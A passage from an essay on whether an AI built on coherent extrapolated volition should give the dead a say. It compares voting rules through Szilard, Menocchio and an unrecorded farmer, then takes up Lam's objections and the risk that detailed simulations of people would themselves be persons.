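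English courts once used a time limit instead. According to Lam, from the late seventeenth century they enforced certain wishes about inheritance for no longer than the lives of the youngest people affected plus 21 years, or about a century in practice. A 100-year limit would include Szilard until 2064 and exclude the other two. It would not favour the literate among the recently dead, but the designers would still need a prior for those who left no records.

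**Representatives for whole groups** suit evidence about groups, such as the layout of a village. One delegate could speak for the farmers of a valley, and the designers could limit the number of seats so that the dead did not outnumber the living. The designers would then partly control the outcome through how they defined the groups. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) cites research showing that language models can predict majorities better than minorities and can caricature groups. Personal information reduces the problem, but the groups that most need a delegate left the least of it. A delegate for Friulian millers would represent Menocchio badly, because a typical miller would probably reject his opinions.

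A delegate for one person is more promising when that person took positions repeatedly. In *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025), a program votes for absent members by inferring what they care about from the options they approved before. Something similar might work for Szilard, but the farmer left no earlier choices to learn from.

**Acting only on conclusions that hold across all plausible reconstructions** removes much of the need to choose between them. In every plausible reconstruction, Szilard would oppose a surprise nuclear attack on a city, Menocchio would probably want courts to stop killing people for their beliefs about God, and the farmer would want fewer children to die. The weakness, as with CEV's safeguard, is that most living people already want these things.

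Whoever decides which reconstructions are plausible gains power, because adding one eccentric version can block a proposal. If the designers kept equal votes and treated any prior from 30% to 70% as plausible, support at the low end could never exceed 35.5%, and no contested proposal would pass. Blocking everything would also preserve present arrangements, which the dead did not choose.

**Leaving the question to the extrapolated living** lets them change their minds later, which is an advantage separate from the political case for a base of living people. Yudkowsky gives a similar reason for starting with humanity's collective volition rather than giving every individual their own wish. A collective system could later hand power to individuals, but an individual system could not change back, and he calls this a "one-way hatch". Likewise, the living could admit the dead later, but if the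 dead began with 93% of the votes, the living could not reduce that share without support from votes determined by the prior.

A living minority could also use some of its own influence on behalf of the dead. According to Arbital, this should work for animals, because a few people who strongly oppose cruelty should prevail if hardly anyone gains much from it. It might work for a particular wish of Szilard's if granting it would take little from other people. Getting full votes for all the dead would be much harder, since the living would lose most of their power. The main objection to this option is that the living would be judging a claim against themselves.

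| Rule | Szilard | Menocchio | The farmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | One vote, mostly his own | One vote, his own on religion and guessed on much else | One vote, which the prior decides |
| Weight by evidence | Some weight | A little, because a court tried him | None |
| Group representatives | Worse off than with a delegate of his own | A delegate who probably disagrees with him | A possible caricature of his neighbours |
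| Only conclusions that hold throughout | Counts on nuclear weapons | Counts on persecution | Counts only where nearly everyone agrees |
| The living decide | They may honour particular wishes | They may honour particular wishes | They have no particular wishes to honour |

The last two rules work best together. The living would start with all the votes, and the AI would tell them which conclusions about the dead hold across the plausible reconstructions and how good the evidence is. Szilard's arguments could still influence them, and nobody would have to invent a vote for the farmer.

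### Whether the dead can learn enough to vote

Lam objects to giving the dead political power at all. He imagines a law that lets people use their wills to keep voting for the same party or cause in every election after they die. The dead would neither gain nor suffer from the results, and they could not keep up with changes in technology, ecology, population or morality, which sound political judgement requires.

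In principle, idealisation answers the objection about learning, because CEV would be based on what Szilard would want if he knew how the Cold War ended. But the learning happens in a model, so the answer is only as accurate as the reconstruction. If the model has Szilard's starting values wrong, it predicts how someone with different values would respond to the news. In the farmer's case, the starting values would come from the designers' own prior, so the model would apply the new information to their assumptions about the farmer.

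One of Lam's examples favours idealisation. A man whose mother died of pneumonia spends his life on a book about a homeopathic cure, and his dying wish is that someone publish it. The living can see that the book is dangerous but publish it out of respect, and hundreds of people die. Lam concludes that they should have considered only what was good for the living. But the man wanted to save people from pneumonia, so if he had known what the book would do, he would presumably have wanted them to burn it.

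Courts already make a crude adjustment of this kind. Under a doctrine called cy-près, when a charity's purpose becomes illegal, its trustees must do the legal thing closest to what the founder wanted. The chocolate maker Milton Hershey left his fortune to a school for poor white orphan boys. The school can no longer turn away children who aren't white, but it must still follow the rest of his plan as closely as it can. Courts applying the doctrine change only what the law forbids, and don't consider whether Hershey would have changed his mind.

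Lam's other objection applies even if the reconstruction is perfect. A fully informed Szilard might still want something that equally well-informed living people do not, and the living would bear the consequences. Lam would always side with the living, because he thinks a dead person's wishes give us no moral reason to fulfill them. Someone who thinks that thwarted wishes can harm the dead will give Szilard's wishes some weight, but could reasonably give them less than the wishes of the living.

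### Whether a detailed model could be a person

A very accurate reconstruction would raise a different problem. To predict how Menocchio would respond to fifty years of learning, an AI might run a model of him so detailed that the model was itself conscious. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, named after Bostrom's term for harm that happens inside an AI's own computations, explains that this would matter if the model were a person at all, whether or not that person was Menocchio.

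Arbital suggests that an AI might consider thousands or millions of models of one person, some of them suffering, and delete those that new evidence ruled out. If the models were people, deleting them would be killing. At a thousand models per person, reconstructing the dead would require 109 trillion models. Poor records could increase that number, because more possible minds would fit them. An efficient AI might instead calculate with a whole range of possible minds at once, without fully simulating any one person, but Arbital warns that even this could involve enough of the right computation to create someone.

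One proposed safeguard is a test that marks a program as either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". A test that always returns "don't know" would never be wrong, but it would not clear any program for use. The hard part is finding a test that clears models good enough to predict people.

In the comments, one reader suggests that an AI with a basic grasp of its makers' views would realise that they object to such simulations, and would avoid them or ask first. Yudkowsky replies that the AI may have to simulate people in detail to work out which computations they would object to. CEV could not easily settle the matter, because predicting what humanity would think about it after long reflection might require the same kind of simulation.

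Yudkowsky suggests in his 2004 paper that approximate prediction may be enough. People imagine how their friends would react without creating new people in their heads, and nobody could predict a person perfectly. He concedes that a ban on conscious models may limit how accurately an AI can predict individuals, though the volition of humanity as a whole might still be predictable.

Such a limit would affect the dead unequally. The farmer would lose nothing, because the evidence about him is far too sparse to support a detailed model. Szilard would lose the most, because his archive might support a very detailed model that the AI would not be allowed to run for ethical reasons.

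Yudkowsky also worries that avoiding conscious models might introduce systematic biases. For example, an AI might leave out intense grief to avoid creating a mind that grieves. It would then underestimate how much losing children changed people, making the same mistake about billions of parents. Arbital mentions running only models that are happy or at least do not suffer, but a model of Menocchio that had never feared the Inquisition would be a poor guide to the real man.
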